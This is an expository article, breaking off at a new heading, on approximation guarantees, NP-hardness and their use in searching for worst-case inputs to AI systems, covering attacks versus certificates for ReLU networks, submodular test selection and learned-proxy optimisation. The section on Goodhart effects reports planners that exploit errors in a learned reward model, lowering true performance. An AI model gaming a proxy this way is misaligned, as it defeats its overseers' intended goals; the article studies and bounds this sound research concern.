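# Approximation guarantees for AI decisions and the difficulty of finding worst-case inputs

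## Approximation guarantees, hardness and worst-case search

An approximation guarantee is a proof that an algorithm's answer is never worse than the best possible answer by more than a stated amount. Computer scientists have studied such guarantees since the 1970s. For many practical problems, such as routing vehicles or placing sensors, they know of no fast way to find the best answer and suspect none exists, so they study how close a fast method can get. AI systems now make decisions of this sort, and people who test these systems face the same difficulty when they look for the input on which a system behaves worst.

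Someone testing a system that plans delivery routes might want to know whether this morning's plan is provably close to the shortest one. They might also want to know how bad the plans can get over every possible list of orders. Both questions are optimisation problems. To answer the first, the tester needs the best value of $V(d)$, where $d$ ranges over the permitted decisions and $V$ measures how good a decision is. To answer the second, the tester needs the greatest value of $L(x)$, where $x$ ranges over the permitted inputs and the loss $L(x)$ measures how badly the system does on $x$. An input that reaches this maximum is called a worst-case input.

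Searching for a worst-case input sometimes requires finding the best decision for each input tried. If the loss is the extra distance in a plan compared with the shortest plan, computing it for even one list of orders requires finding the shortest plan. Safety testers usually prefer a loss they can read off directly, such as the amount by which a controller's output exceeds a limit. That loss is quick to compute for one input, but there are far too many inputs to check them all.

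### Ratio and additive error

OPT is the best possible value, and ALG is the value an algorithm returns. When larger values are better, an algorithm has approximation ratio α if ALG is at least OPT/α on every instance. When smaller values are better, ALG must be at most α times OPT on every instance. In both cases α is at least 1, and α = 1 means the algorithm is exact.

Some papers instead state a relative error ε, meaning that ALG is at least (1 − ε) OPT. This is equivalent to a ratio of α = 1/(1 − ε), so an error of 0.1 is a ratio of about 1.11, 0.5 is a ratio of 2, and 0.9 is a ratio of 10. A relative error of 1 provides no meaningful guarantee.

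An additive guarantee with error δ means instead that ALG is at least OPT − δ. It is meaningful only on a fixed scale. If a user could multiply all the rewards in a problem by a thousand, run the algorithm and divide the result by a thousand, the error would shrink by the same factor, and a large enough multiplier would make the solution essentially exact. Theorems about additive error therefore assume a fixed range, typically with all losses between 0 and 1. On that scale, an additive error of 0.1 is a strong guarantee when the optimum is 0.9 but a useless one when the optimum is 0.05.

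A proven ratio would be valuable for worst-case search. Suppose a search method has a ratio of 2, and the worst input it finds on some system has a loss of 0.3. Then no permitted input has a loss above 0.6, so the search also gives the tester a safety proof. Without the ratio, the same search shows only that a loss of 0.3 is possible.

### Guarantees in advance and bounds afterwards

One can prove that an answer is near the optimum without knowing the optimum, by comparing the answer with a bound that is easier to compute. The Max-Cut problem, for example, is to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible are cut, meaning that they run between the groups. A simple algorithm takes the nodes one at a time and puts each into whichever group cuts more of its links to the nodes already placed. Each step cuts at least half of those links, so the algorithm cuts at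 least half of all links in the end. No split can cut more than all of them, so for every graph the ratio of the optimum to the algorithm's answer is at most 2.

Researchers can also prove a bound for a single instance after finding a solution. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden on 18 March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June researchers had proved that no tour of those places could be shorter than 855,528 units. Helsgaun's tour was therefore at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible tour, a ratio of at most about 1.00008. In May 2004 the lower bound reached 855,597, which proved the tour optimal. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine.

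That bound is far tighter than most guarantees given in advance, but it applies to one map, and nobody knew beforehand how tight it would be. For tours with straight-line distances in the plane, a polynomial-time approximation scheme does give a guarantee in advance. The user picks any ε above zero and gets a tour at most 1 + ε times as long as the shortest, in time that grows polynomially with the number of places. The exponent may grow very quickly as ε shrinks, so the existence of a scheme does not by itself make a ratio of 1.00008 practical.

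### What "hard" means, and on which assumptions

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input length. NP is the class whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it only requires looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group.

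A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes the two differ and expects no proof in his lifetime. A proof in November 2026 showed that VP differs from VNP. These algebraic relatives of P and NP concern the computation of polynomials by arithmetic circuits, and the proof leaves the original question open. Nearly every claim in this field that no efficient algorithm exists is therefore qualified with "unless P = NP". Such claims are also about the hardest instances. Fortnow notes that P could differ from NP while practical solvers still work well on the problems people care about.

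Two larger classes, PSPACE and EXP, also come up. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many problems that require a good reply to every possible development belong here, including some forms of planning under partial observation. PSPACE contains all of NP, but nobody has even proved that it is larger than P. EXP contains the problems solvable in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$. A classical theorem shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when given enough extra time, so EXP contains problems outside P. An EXP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

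Finer claims about running time used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true/false variables or their negations to hold, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. ETH asserted that the time needed is at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. It is false. In October 2026 OpenAI, and shortly afterwards Anthropic, produced faster algorithms. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as a polynomial factor times

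$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

By late November, Cook (2026) had reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. It lowers the exponent in the running time only slightly, from $n$ to about $0.97n$ for a million variables, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the hidden constant. This improvement does not carry over to every problem in NP, because many translations into 3-SAT create too many variables.

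Much of the older literature on approximation and verification assumes ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed ε > 0, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Many old results can then be repaired mechanically. If a polynomial-time translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into an instance of another problem of size about $s^b$, then under SH no algorithm solves that problem in time $2^{L^{1/b-\varepsilon}}$ on inputs of length $L$. With $b = 2$, a result that used to exclude $2^{o(\sqrt{L})}$ now excludes, say, $2^{L^{0.49}}$. This method cannot repair results that depended on a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

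Some problems have a parameter $k$ that is small in practice. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, contrasts two such problems on graphs. In Vertex Cover, the task is to find $k$ nodes that touch every link, and an algorithm solves it in time $2^k$ times a polynomial in the number of nodes $n$. In Clique, the task is to find $k$ nodes that are all linked to one another, and checking every group of $k$ nodes takes about $n^k$ steps. For $k = 10$ and a million nodes, $2^k$ is about a thousand, while $n^k$ is $10^{60}$. Problems like Vertex Cover are fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), meaning that the non-polynomial part of the running time depends only on $k$. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as Clique in this sense, and the standard assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

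The refutation of ETH does not refute FPT ≠ W[1], but it removes the earlier support for the stronger claim that the exponent of $n$ in the running time for Clique must grow in proportion to $k$. Molter describes how Stefan Szeider recovers this claim by directly assuming that a grid version of Clique is hard.

### How a gap rules out approximation

Even when finding the optimum is NP-hard, a fast algorithm may still approximate it well. Max-Cut is NP-hard, for example, but the algorithm above achieves a ratio of 2. Theorists use a gap reduction to show that approximating a problem is hard too.

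Suppose that a polynomial-time translation turns every 3-SAT formula into an optimisation problem whose optimum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 if it is not. An approximation algorithm with ratio 1.9 must return at least 1/1.9, or about 0.53, when the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise it returns at most 0.5, because no solution has a higher value. Comparing the result with 0.5 therefore decides 3-SAT. The same argument works for any ratio below 2 and any additive error below 1/2, so a polynomial-time algorithm with such a guarantee would imply that P = NP. The argument fails at a ratio of exactly 2, because the algorithm might return 0.5 in both cases.

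A larger gap between the optimal values on yes-instances and no-instances rules out more approximation ratios. If the optimum is zero on no-instances and positive on yes-instances, no finite ratio is achievable, because any approximation with a finite ratio must return a positive value when the optimum is positive. For example, in worst-case search, if it is NP-hard to decide whether any permitted input breaks a rule, and the loss is zero when no rule is broken, then no finite ratio is possible unless P = NP.

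A hardness proof may leave only a small gap between yes-instances and no-instances. In a formula with 1,000 clauses, for example, the most clauses that any assignment can satisfy is 1,000 for a yes-instance and may be 999 for a no-instance, which rules out only approximation ratios below about 1.001. The PCP theorem, a 1990s result on proofs that a checker can test by reading a few random places, supplies translations in which every no-instance falls short by at least a fixed fraction of the clauses, however long the formula. Theorists then widen the gap by repetition. In one standard set-up, a checker puts questions to two provers who cannot communicate. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), Ran Raz proved in 1998 that if the checker asks $\ell$ independent sets of questions at once, the chance that the provers pass on a no-instance falls as $2^{-c\ell}$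 for some constant $c > 0$. On a yes-instance they still pass every time. Repetition also makes the instance larger, with its size growing roughly as the $\ell$-th power of the original.

The Chronology concerns Set Cover, a problem whose threshold matters for neural networks. Given $n$ elements and a collection of sets, the task is to choose as few sets as possible so that every element lies in at least one of them. A greedy method always takes the set that covers the most uncovered elements. If $k$ sets suffice, at every stage some set covers at least $1/k$ of the remaining elements. After $t$ choices, at most $n(1 - 1/k)^t$ elements are left, which is less than $ne^{-t/k}$. This bound falls to 1 when $t$ reaches $k \ln n$, so the greedy method needs at most about $\ln n$ times the minimum number of sets, or 6.9 times for a thousand elements and 13.8 times for a million.

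Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor appreciably better than $\ln n$ on all instances. Raz's lemma gave hardness only up to $c \log n$ with $c$ below 1/4, and it required a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because the repeated instances were somewhat larger than polynomial. Uriel Feige later raised the limit to $(1 - \varepsilon)\ln n$, also under a stronger assumption. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) then proved that approximation within this limit is NP-hard for every ε > 0. The algorithm's guarantee and the hardness bound therefore match at about $\ln n$, which is as exact an account of a problem's approximability as the theory offers.

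For many other problems, the matching limit long depended on an extra assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture. In the best-known case, Max-Cut, an algorithm based on semidefinite programming, which replaces each either/or choice with a vector and optimises over the vectors, achieves a ratio of about 1.14. The conjecture implied that no efficient algorithm does better. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, together with direct proofs of NP-hardness for its main applications, as Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. Those limits now depend only on P ≠ NP.

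### Attack and certificate

The systems in question here are often ReLU networks. Such a network passes its input $x$ through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and replaces every negative result with zero:

$$\phi_k(x) = \max(0,\; W_k\,\phi_{k-1}(x) + b_k), \qquad \phi_0(x) = x.$$

The last layer omits the max. Once we fix which units are active (above zero), the network is a linear function plus a constant. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, and finding its greatest output on one piece is easy. But $N$ units allow up to $2^N$ combinations of active and inactive units, and the worst input may lie in the piece for any combination that occurs.

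A network with one input and two units is enough to show how a tester can approach the worst case from both sides. Let the loss be

$$L(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1)$$

for inputs between 0 and 2. A tester who tries $x = 0.8$ finds a loss of 0.8, which proves that the worst case is at least 0.8. For a limit in the other direction, bound each unit separately. The first term is at most 2, and the second never adds anything, so no input has a loss above 2. This is a certificate, and it holds for all the inputs between 0 and 2 although the tester has tried only one of them. The true worst case is 1, at $x = 1$. The certificate is loose because it combines the first term's value at $x = 2$ with the second term's value at $x = 1$ or below, and no single input produces both.

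An attack is an input that someone has found, so it proves a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, while a certificate proves an upper bound. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two. More searching may raise the lower bound and a better proof may reduce the upper bound, but a long search that finds nothing does not change the upper bound. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for grantees of the US National Science Foundation and other researchers, says that in practice testing and simulation are widely used but give no formal guarantee, while formal verification gives one but scales badly. Verification also needs the requirement to be stated mathematically, and many requirements about meaning have no such statement.

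The bounds switch direction when the quantity of interest is the minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the network's decision. A successful attack of size 0.3 gives an upper bound of 0.3 on this minimum, and a certificate that no change smaller than 0.1 works would give a lower bound of 0.1. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the approximation ratio of a certificate as $\alpha = r_0/r$, where $r_0$ is the true minimum and $r$ is the certified radius. In this example $r_0$ is unknown but at most 0.3, so the ratio is at most 3. The paper also extends the Set Cover threshold to networks, for changes measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates.

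If no efficient algorithm achieves approximation ratio α, then no efficient method can return an attack and a certificate within a factor α of each other on every network. The two may still match on a particular network, as the tour length and the lower bound did for Sweden.

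## Decision tasks with a proven guarantee

The guarantee for Max-Cut uses the total number of links as an easily computed limit on the optimum. Several other kinds of decision problem have enough structure to provide such a limit for every instance. They include some forms of planning, choosing what to test, finding routes and acting on uncertain predictions.

### Planning when the state is visible

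A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential decisions. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state at each step, and the aim is to find the policy with the greatest expected total reward.

With 1,000 states, ten actions and 50 steps, there are $10^{50{,}000}$ policies. Nobody needs to try them all, because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Dynamic programming uses this fact to work backwards from the end. Let $V_k(s)$ be the best expected reward from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, and set $V_0(s) = 0$. Then

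$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big].$$

The example requires computing 50,000 values at about 10,000 multiplications each, or about 500 million in total. The resulting policy is exactly optimal.

If the process has no last step, planners usually discount the future by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first $K$ steps add at most $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$ to the total. A plan that is optimal for $K$ steps therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most this amount. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $K = 100$, the shortfall is under 0.0003, while the maximum possible total is 10.

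The method has to go through every state, which seriously limits its use in practice because a system with 40 yes/no features has about a trillion states. The agent must also be able to see the state, since planning with a hidden state is far harder. Finally, the method needs the right probabilities. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) analyses planners that estimate the probabilities from data, and separates the planning error from the error in the estimated model. The planning error shrinks like $\gamma^K$ with the number of rounds $K$, but more computation doesn't reduce the model error.

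### Choosing tests under diminishing returns

Suppose a tester has time for only $k$ of the $n$ available tests and wants to reveal as many failure modes as possible. Let $f(S)$ be the number of failure modes that a set of tests $S$ reveals. Adding a test never reduces $f$, so $f$ is monotone. It is also submodular, meaning that a test adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it:

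$$f(S \cup \{e\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{e\}) - f(T) \qquad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T,\ e \notin T.$$

A test that reveals failure modes 3 and 4 adds two to the count if it runs first, and nothing if earlier tests have already revealed both.

The greedy method always picks the test that reveals the most new failure modes. Suppose there are six failure modes and time to run two of three tests. Test A reveals failure modes {1,2,3,4}, B reveals {1,2,5} and C reveals {3,4,6}. The greedy method picks A first, which reveals four. Either remaining test then adds one more, for a total of five. Running B and C would have revealed all six.

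Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy never does much worse than this. Let OPT be the value of the best set $S^*$ of $k$ tests, and let $S_i$ be the greedy set after $i$ choices, with $f(S_0) = 0$. Then

$$\text{OPT} \;\le\; f(S_i \cup S^*) \;\le\; f(S_i) + \sum_{e \in S^*} \big[f(S_i \cup \{e\}) - f(S_i)\big] \;\le\; f(S_i) + k\,\big[f(S_{i+1}) - f(S_i)\big].$$

The first inequality holds because $f$ is monotone. The next holds because $f$ is submodular, so adding the tests of $S^*$ one after another gains no more than the sum of their separate gains. The last holds because greedy's next choice gains at least as much as any test in $S^*$. Each choice therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to OPT. After $k$ choices the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k\,\text{OPT}$, which is less than OPT/e, so greedy reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum, or about 63.2%, an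 approximation ratio of about 1.58. For $k = 2$ the bound is 75%, and greedy's five out of six is 83%.

The same inequalities also bound the optimum for a particular instance. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, point out that for any set $S$, the optimum is at most $f(S)$ plus the $k$ largest gains still available. After greedy has picked A and B in the example, C would add one more failure mode and nothing else would add any, so the optimum is at most six. The tester has proved this without trying B and C together.

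Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve the 63.2% guarantee to $1 - 1/e + \varepsilon$ for any ε > 0. The proof is a gap reduction from 3-SAT. Roughly, it builds sets that each cover $1/k$ of the points. If the formula is satisfiable, $k$ of the sets cover everything without overlapping. If every assignment fails a fixed fraction of the clauses, the sets overlap as though placed at random. Each new set then leaves a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the remaining points uncovered, so $k$ sets cover only about $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$ of all the points.

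Extra computation improves the guarantee slightly when $k$ is small. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied a method that tries every possible starting group of $q$ items and completes each one greedily. When $k = 10$, plain greedy guarantees 65.1%. Trying every first item raises this to 68.8% but multiplies the work by about $n$. They proved that no algorithm using a comparable amount of computation can guarantee more.

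A tester may want to reveal every failure mode with as few tests as possible, which is the Set Cover problem. Golovin and Krause cite a 1982 result of Wolsey that can give a much better bound than the general $\ln n$ factor. If no single test reveals more than four failure modes, the greedy algorithm needs at most $1 + \ln 4$, or about 2.4, times the minimum number of tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a greedy algorithm to look for the smallest set of scenarios that covers the malfunctions of an automated vehicle.

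### When each result affects the next choice

A tester usually sees the result of one test before choosing the next. Golovin and Krause extend the theory to this case. In their example, a planner installs sensors that may fail and learns whether each one works only after installing it. They define $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ as the expected gain from item $e$ given the observations $\psi$ so far. The problem is adaptive submodular if this gain never rises as observations accumulate. If expected gains are also never negative, choosing the item with the greatest expected gain at each step achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the expected value of the best adaptive policy.

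The guarantee weakens gradually if the planner can only estimate the gains. If each choice has at least half the greatest available gain, the policy still achieves at least $1 - e^{-1/2}$, or about 39%, of the best policy's expected value. If each of $k$ choices is within a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ of the greatest gain, the policy loses at most $k\varepsilon$ more than it would with exact gains.

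Expected gains rise when some items are clues. Suppose a prize lies in one of 1,024 boxes, and ten other items each reveal one binary digit of that box's number. With eleven picks, a planner can collect all the clues and then open the right box. But a clue has no immediate value, so the greedy policy opens eleven boxes and wins with probability 11/1,024, about 1%. Golovin and Krause use a version with clues that encode the location in a more complicated way. They prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio much better than the number of items without adaptive submodularity.

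Many testing problems may contain clues of this kind. One test might produce the log file that shows where to look next, and two tests might reveal a fault only when run together. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes that expected coverage is submodular but that adaptive selection requires further conditions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses greedy selection to choose parts of a prompt, for an objective that nobody has shown to be monotone or submodular. It treats greedy selection as a heuristic and relies on a bound computed for each instance.

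### Weighted A* search

A* search finds a shortest route through a graph, such as a road map or the positions of a puzzle. For each place $n$ it has reached, it stores the length $g(n)$ of the shortest known route there and an estimate $h(n)$ of the remaining distance to the goal. The estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining distance, as with straight-line distance on a road map. A* always extends the route to the place with the smallest $g(n) + h(n)$. If the estimate is admissible, the first complete route it selects this way is optimal.

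On hard problems, A* can take too long because it has to rule out every route that might be slightly shorter. Weighted A* instead ranks places by $g(n) + w\,h(n)$, with $w$ above 1. As *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) explains, this makes the search favor places near the goal, and it usually finishes much sooner. The route it finds is at most $w$ times as long as the shortest one.

To see why, let $C^*$ be the optimal cost and $C$ the cost of the route that weighted A* returns. When the search settles on the goal, either $C = C^*$ or some place $y$ on an optimal route is still waiting, and the search already has a cheapest route to $y$. (This assumes that the search returns to a place whenever it finds a cheaper way there.) The estimate $h$ is zero at the goal, so the goal's rank is $C$. Since the search chose the goal ahead of $y$,

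$$C \;\le\; g(y) + w\,h(y) \;\le\; w\,\big(g(y) + h(y)\big) \;\le\; w\,C^*.$$

*Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) generalises this proof to a search that works from both ends at once.

The returned route is often much better than the bound guarantees. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) gives evidence for this from 568 problems and six kinds of estimate, and argues for computing a second bound after the search finds a route. One such bound uses the smallest value of $g(n) + h(n)$ among the waiting places, since no route can cost less than this. If this value is 10 and the search finds a route of cost 12, the route is within a factor of 1.2 of the optimum, even if the user set $w$ to 2.

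A neural network trained to estimate distances can guide a search well, but its estimates aren't guaranteed to be admissible. If they can exceed the true remaining cost by a factor of up to β, the guarantee weakens from $w$ to $w\beta$, and for most networks nobody knows β. Focal search avoids this problem by using one estimate to guarantee the route's cost and another to guide the search. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) describes how an admissible estimate $h(n)$ determines which places are eligible, namely those whose $g(n) + h(n)$ is at most $w$ times the smallest such value. Any rule may then choose among them. A bad learned guide makes the search slower, but the route still costs at most $w\,C^*$. The bound doesn't cover search time, which may be exponential in the worst case.

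### Advice from a learned predictor

An online algorithm must act before it has all its input. Its competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio of its cost to the cost of the best decisions in hindsight. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) give online algorithms a machine-learned prediction and seek two guarantees. An algorithm is β-consistent if its ratio is at most β when the prediction is correct, and γ-robust if its ratio is at most γ however wrong the prediction is.

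Ski rental is a simple example. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $b$, and does not know how many days $x$ the skiing will last. In hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of $b$ and $x$. Without a prediction, the skier can rent for $b - 1$ days and then buy, which never costs more than twice the optimum. No deterministic rule has a better worst-case ratio of cost to optimum.

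Now suppose a predictor estimates the number of days as $y$. Trusting the estimate is 1-consistent but has no robustness. If skis cost 100 and the estimate is for a short season, the skier rents every day. If the season then lasts 10,000 days, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100.

Kumar and colleagues use a parameter λ between 0 and 1 to limit how much the skier relies on the prediction. If the predicted season is at least $b$ days, the skier buys at the start of day $\lceil \lambda b \rceil$. Otherwise the skier buys at the start of day $\lceil b/\lambda \rceil$. With $b = 100$ and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200, with the following outcomes.

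| Predicted season | Actual season | Skier's cost | Best cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | Under 100 days | number of days | number of days | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

In general the algorithm is $(1 + \lambda)$-consistent and $(1 + 1/\lambda)$-robust. With λ = 0.5, its cost is at most 1.5 times the best possible cost when the prediction is right, and at most 3 times when it is wrong. The ratio grows smoothly with the prediction error. If the prediction is off by ten days and the best possible cost is 100, the ratio is at most 1.7.

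The worst case of 3 is higher than the 2 that the skier could guarantee by ignoring the predictor. Any deterministic rule that does better than this guarantee when the prediction is right must do worse when it is wrong. Suppose the predictor expects a very long season and the skier buys on some day $m \le b$. If the prediction is right, the ratio is $(b + m - 1)/b$. If the season ends on day $m$, the ratio is $(b + m - 1)/m$. Lowering the first ratio requires a smaller $m$, which raises the second. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves a similar limit for predictors that give a probability distribution. Any algorithm whose extra cost is of order $\sqrt{b}$ under a perfect prediction must risk an extra cost of order $b \log b$ under a bad one.

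### Bayesian networks, where approximation fails

A Bayesian network describes how variables depend on one another. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that directly influence it. A medical network might link diseases to symptoms, and a doctor might ask for the probability of a disease given one test result. Every table may be small, but Dagum and Luby (1997) state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that approximating such a probability "in any sense" is NP-hard, even with only one piece of evidence.

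A short construction shows why. It starts with a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and makes each variable a fair coin toss. Further nodes compute whether the formula holds, and a separate alarm goes off with probability $4^{-n}$. Given that the formula holds or the alarm has gone off, the question is how probable it is that the formula holds. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the answer is 0. If it is satisfiable, at least one of the $2^n$ assignments works, so the formula holds with probability at least $2^{-n}$. This is far more likely than the alarm going off, so the answer is at least $1/(1 + 2^{-n})$, which is almost 1. Any approximation with a finite ratio, or with an additive error slightly below 1/2, would therefore decide 3-SAT.

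This construction depends on a probability extremely close to 0. Dagum and Luby also give an efficient randomised algorithm for networks without such extreme probabilities. A simple sampling method fails when the evidence is rare, because almost none of the samples agree with it.

### Guarantees about a proxy

These guarantees all apply to the function the algorithm optimises, which may not be the one people care about. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, used greedy selection to choose benchmarks for language models and found that seven out of twelve give 90% coverage, but only of what the twelve measure. Wang also split the twelve at random into six visible and six hidden benchmarks, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the best model on the visible benchmarks was not the best on the hidden ones. Similarly, *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026)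 has a guarantee for the score of the examples it selects, but had to test by experiment whether those examples lead to better prompts.

If the proxy is close enough to the true objective, part of the guarantee carries over. Let $f$ be the true objective and $g$ the proxy, and suppose they differ by at most δ on every option. Suppose the algorithm returns an option $S$ whose proxy value is at least a fraction $c$ of the proxy's optimum. If $S^*$ is the best option under $f$, with value OPT, then

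$$f(S) \;\ge\; g(S) - \delta \;\ge\; c\,g(S^*) - \delta \;\ge\; c\,(\text{OPT} - \delta) - \delta \;=\; c\cdot\text{OPT} - (1 + c)\,\delta.$$

With $c = 0.632$, OPT = 100 and δ = 5, the true value is at least 55, compared with at least 63.2 for a perfect proxy.

The proxy also needs the right structure, because otherwise the algorithm may not reach the fraction $c$. A function can be very close to submodular without being submodular. Horel and Singer (2024), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, show that when choosing $k$ items, greedy keeps nearly all of its guarantee if the relative error is well below $1/k$. Once the error is appreciably larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$, no algorithm with a polynomial number of evaluations can guarantee any constant fraction on every instance. Their proof uses errors chosen to be as harmful as possible. Random errors are less harmful, and Bhawalkar,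 Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise*, show how to keep the original guarantees under random noise, even if evaluating the same set again always returns the same wrong value.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The derivation above uses the proxy's error on only two options, the true optimum and the option the algorithm picks. Nobody knows in advance which option the algorithm will pick, and it tends to pick ones that the proxy overrates. Suppose there are a million options and the proxy is exact on all but one, which it scores at 200 although its true value is 0. If every other option is worth at most 100, an exact optimiser picks the bad one. The average error is only 0.0002, and a check of 10,000 random options has a 99% chance of missing the bad one.

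Collecting more samples may not help. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) studied coverage functions, such as the count of failure modes in the testing example. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum from a polynomial number of random sets and their values, even though such samples are enough to learn the function accurately on most sets. Greedy reaches $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum when it can query the value of any set. In their construction, one group of items is much more valuable than the others, but only when a set contains many items from it. Small sampled sets contain too few of these items to show the difference, and large ones contain other items that hide it. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) avoids this limit by assuming that the samples also carry information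 about the function's structure.

Robot planners show how the problem arises in practice. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied planners that sample 256 action sequences around a policy copied from demonstrations, score each with a reward model learned from human preferences, and favour those with high scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the sampled plans. If the planner chooses evenly among the best $k$ of $N$ plans, then

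$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma\sqrt{N/k - 1},$$

where the gain is relative to a random one of the sampled plans. For the best half of the plans the factor multiplying σ is 1, but for the single best of 256 it is about 16. They also prove that no way of choosing can guarantee a gain once σ reaches the standard deviation of the scores themselves.

In their experiments, harder search reduced the true return by up to 76%, although the scorers matched 75–97% of the held-out labels. With human labels, a robot that searched hard never opened a drawer in 20 runs, while the copied policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. The planner used the true simulator, so these failures came from the scorer. The safest remedy they tested estimates σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals and uses the estimate to limit the search. On the drawer task and a similar one, this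 remedy kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return, which prevented most of the damage but was still worse than not searching. It also cannot detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

Another approach is to prove a bound for every option at once, so that it holds however the optimiser chooses. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) does this for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Suppose the data give a set of possible worlds that contains the true one with 95% probability. For any pair of policies, the method looks for the new policy's smallest advantage over the old one across all those worlds. If a lower bound on that advantage is positive, the new policy is better in the true world too, provided the set contains it. The 95% applies to all pairs of policies together, so an optimiser may pick its policies after examining the set. When the set is large, the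 method often cannot guarantee any advantage.

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) gives a similarly conditional guarantee for finding the scenario in which a learned network controller falls furthest short of what was achievable. The scenario the search returns is close to the worst one, with an error equal to the sum of how far the search falls short of its own optimum and how far the reference solution is from the best achievable performance. The theorem assumes a bound on the search error, and the paper does not claim that any particular reinforcement-learning algorithm meets it.

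## Decisions with hidden information

Dynamic programming finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states, but only if the agent can see which state it is in. Often the agent has only partial information about the state. Unless P = NP, no planner can both run in polynomial time and guarantee a near-optimal policy on every such task. A planner can come close to doing both when each observation carries enough information about the hidden state.

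### Beliefs and policies

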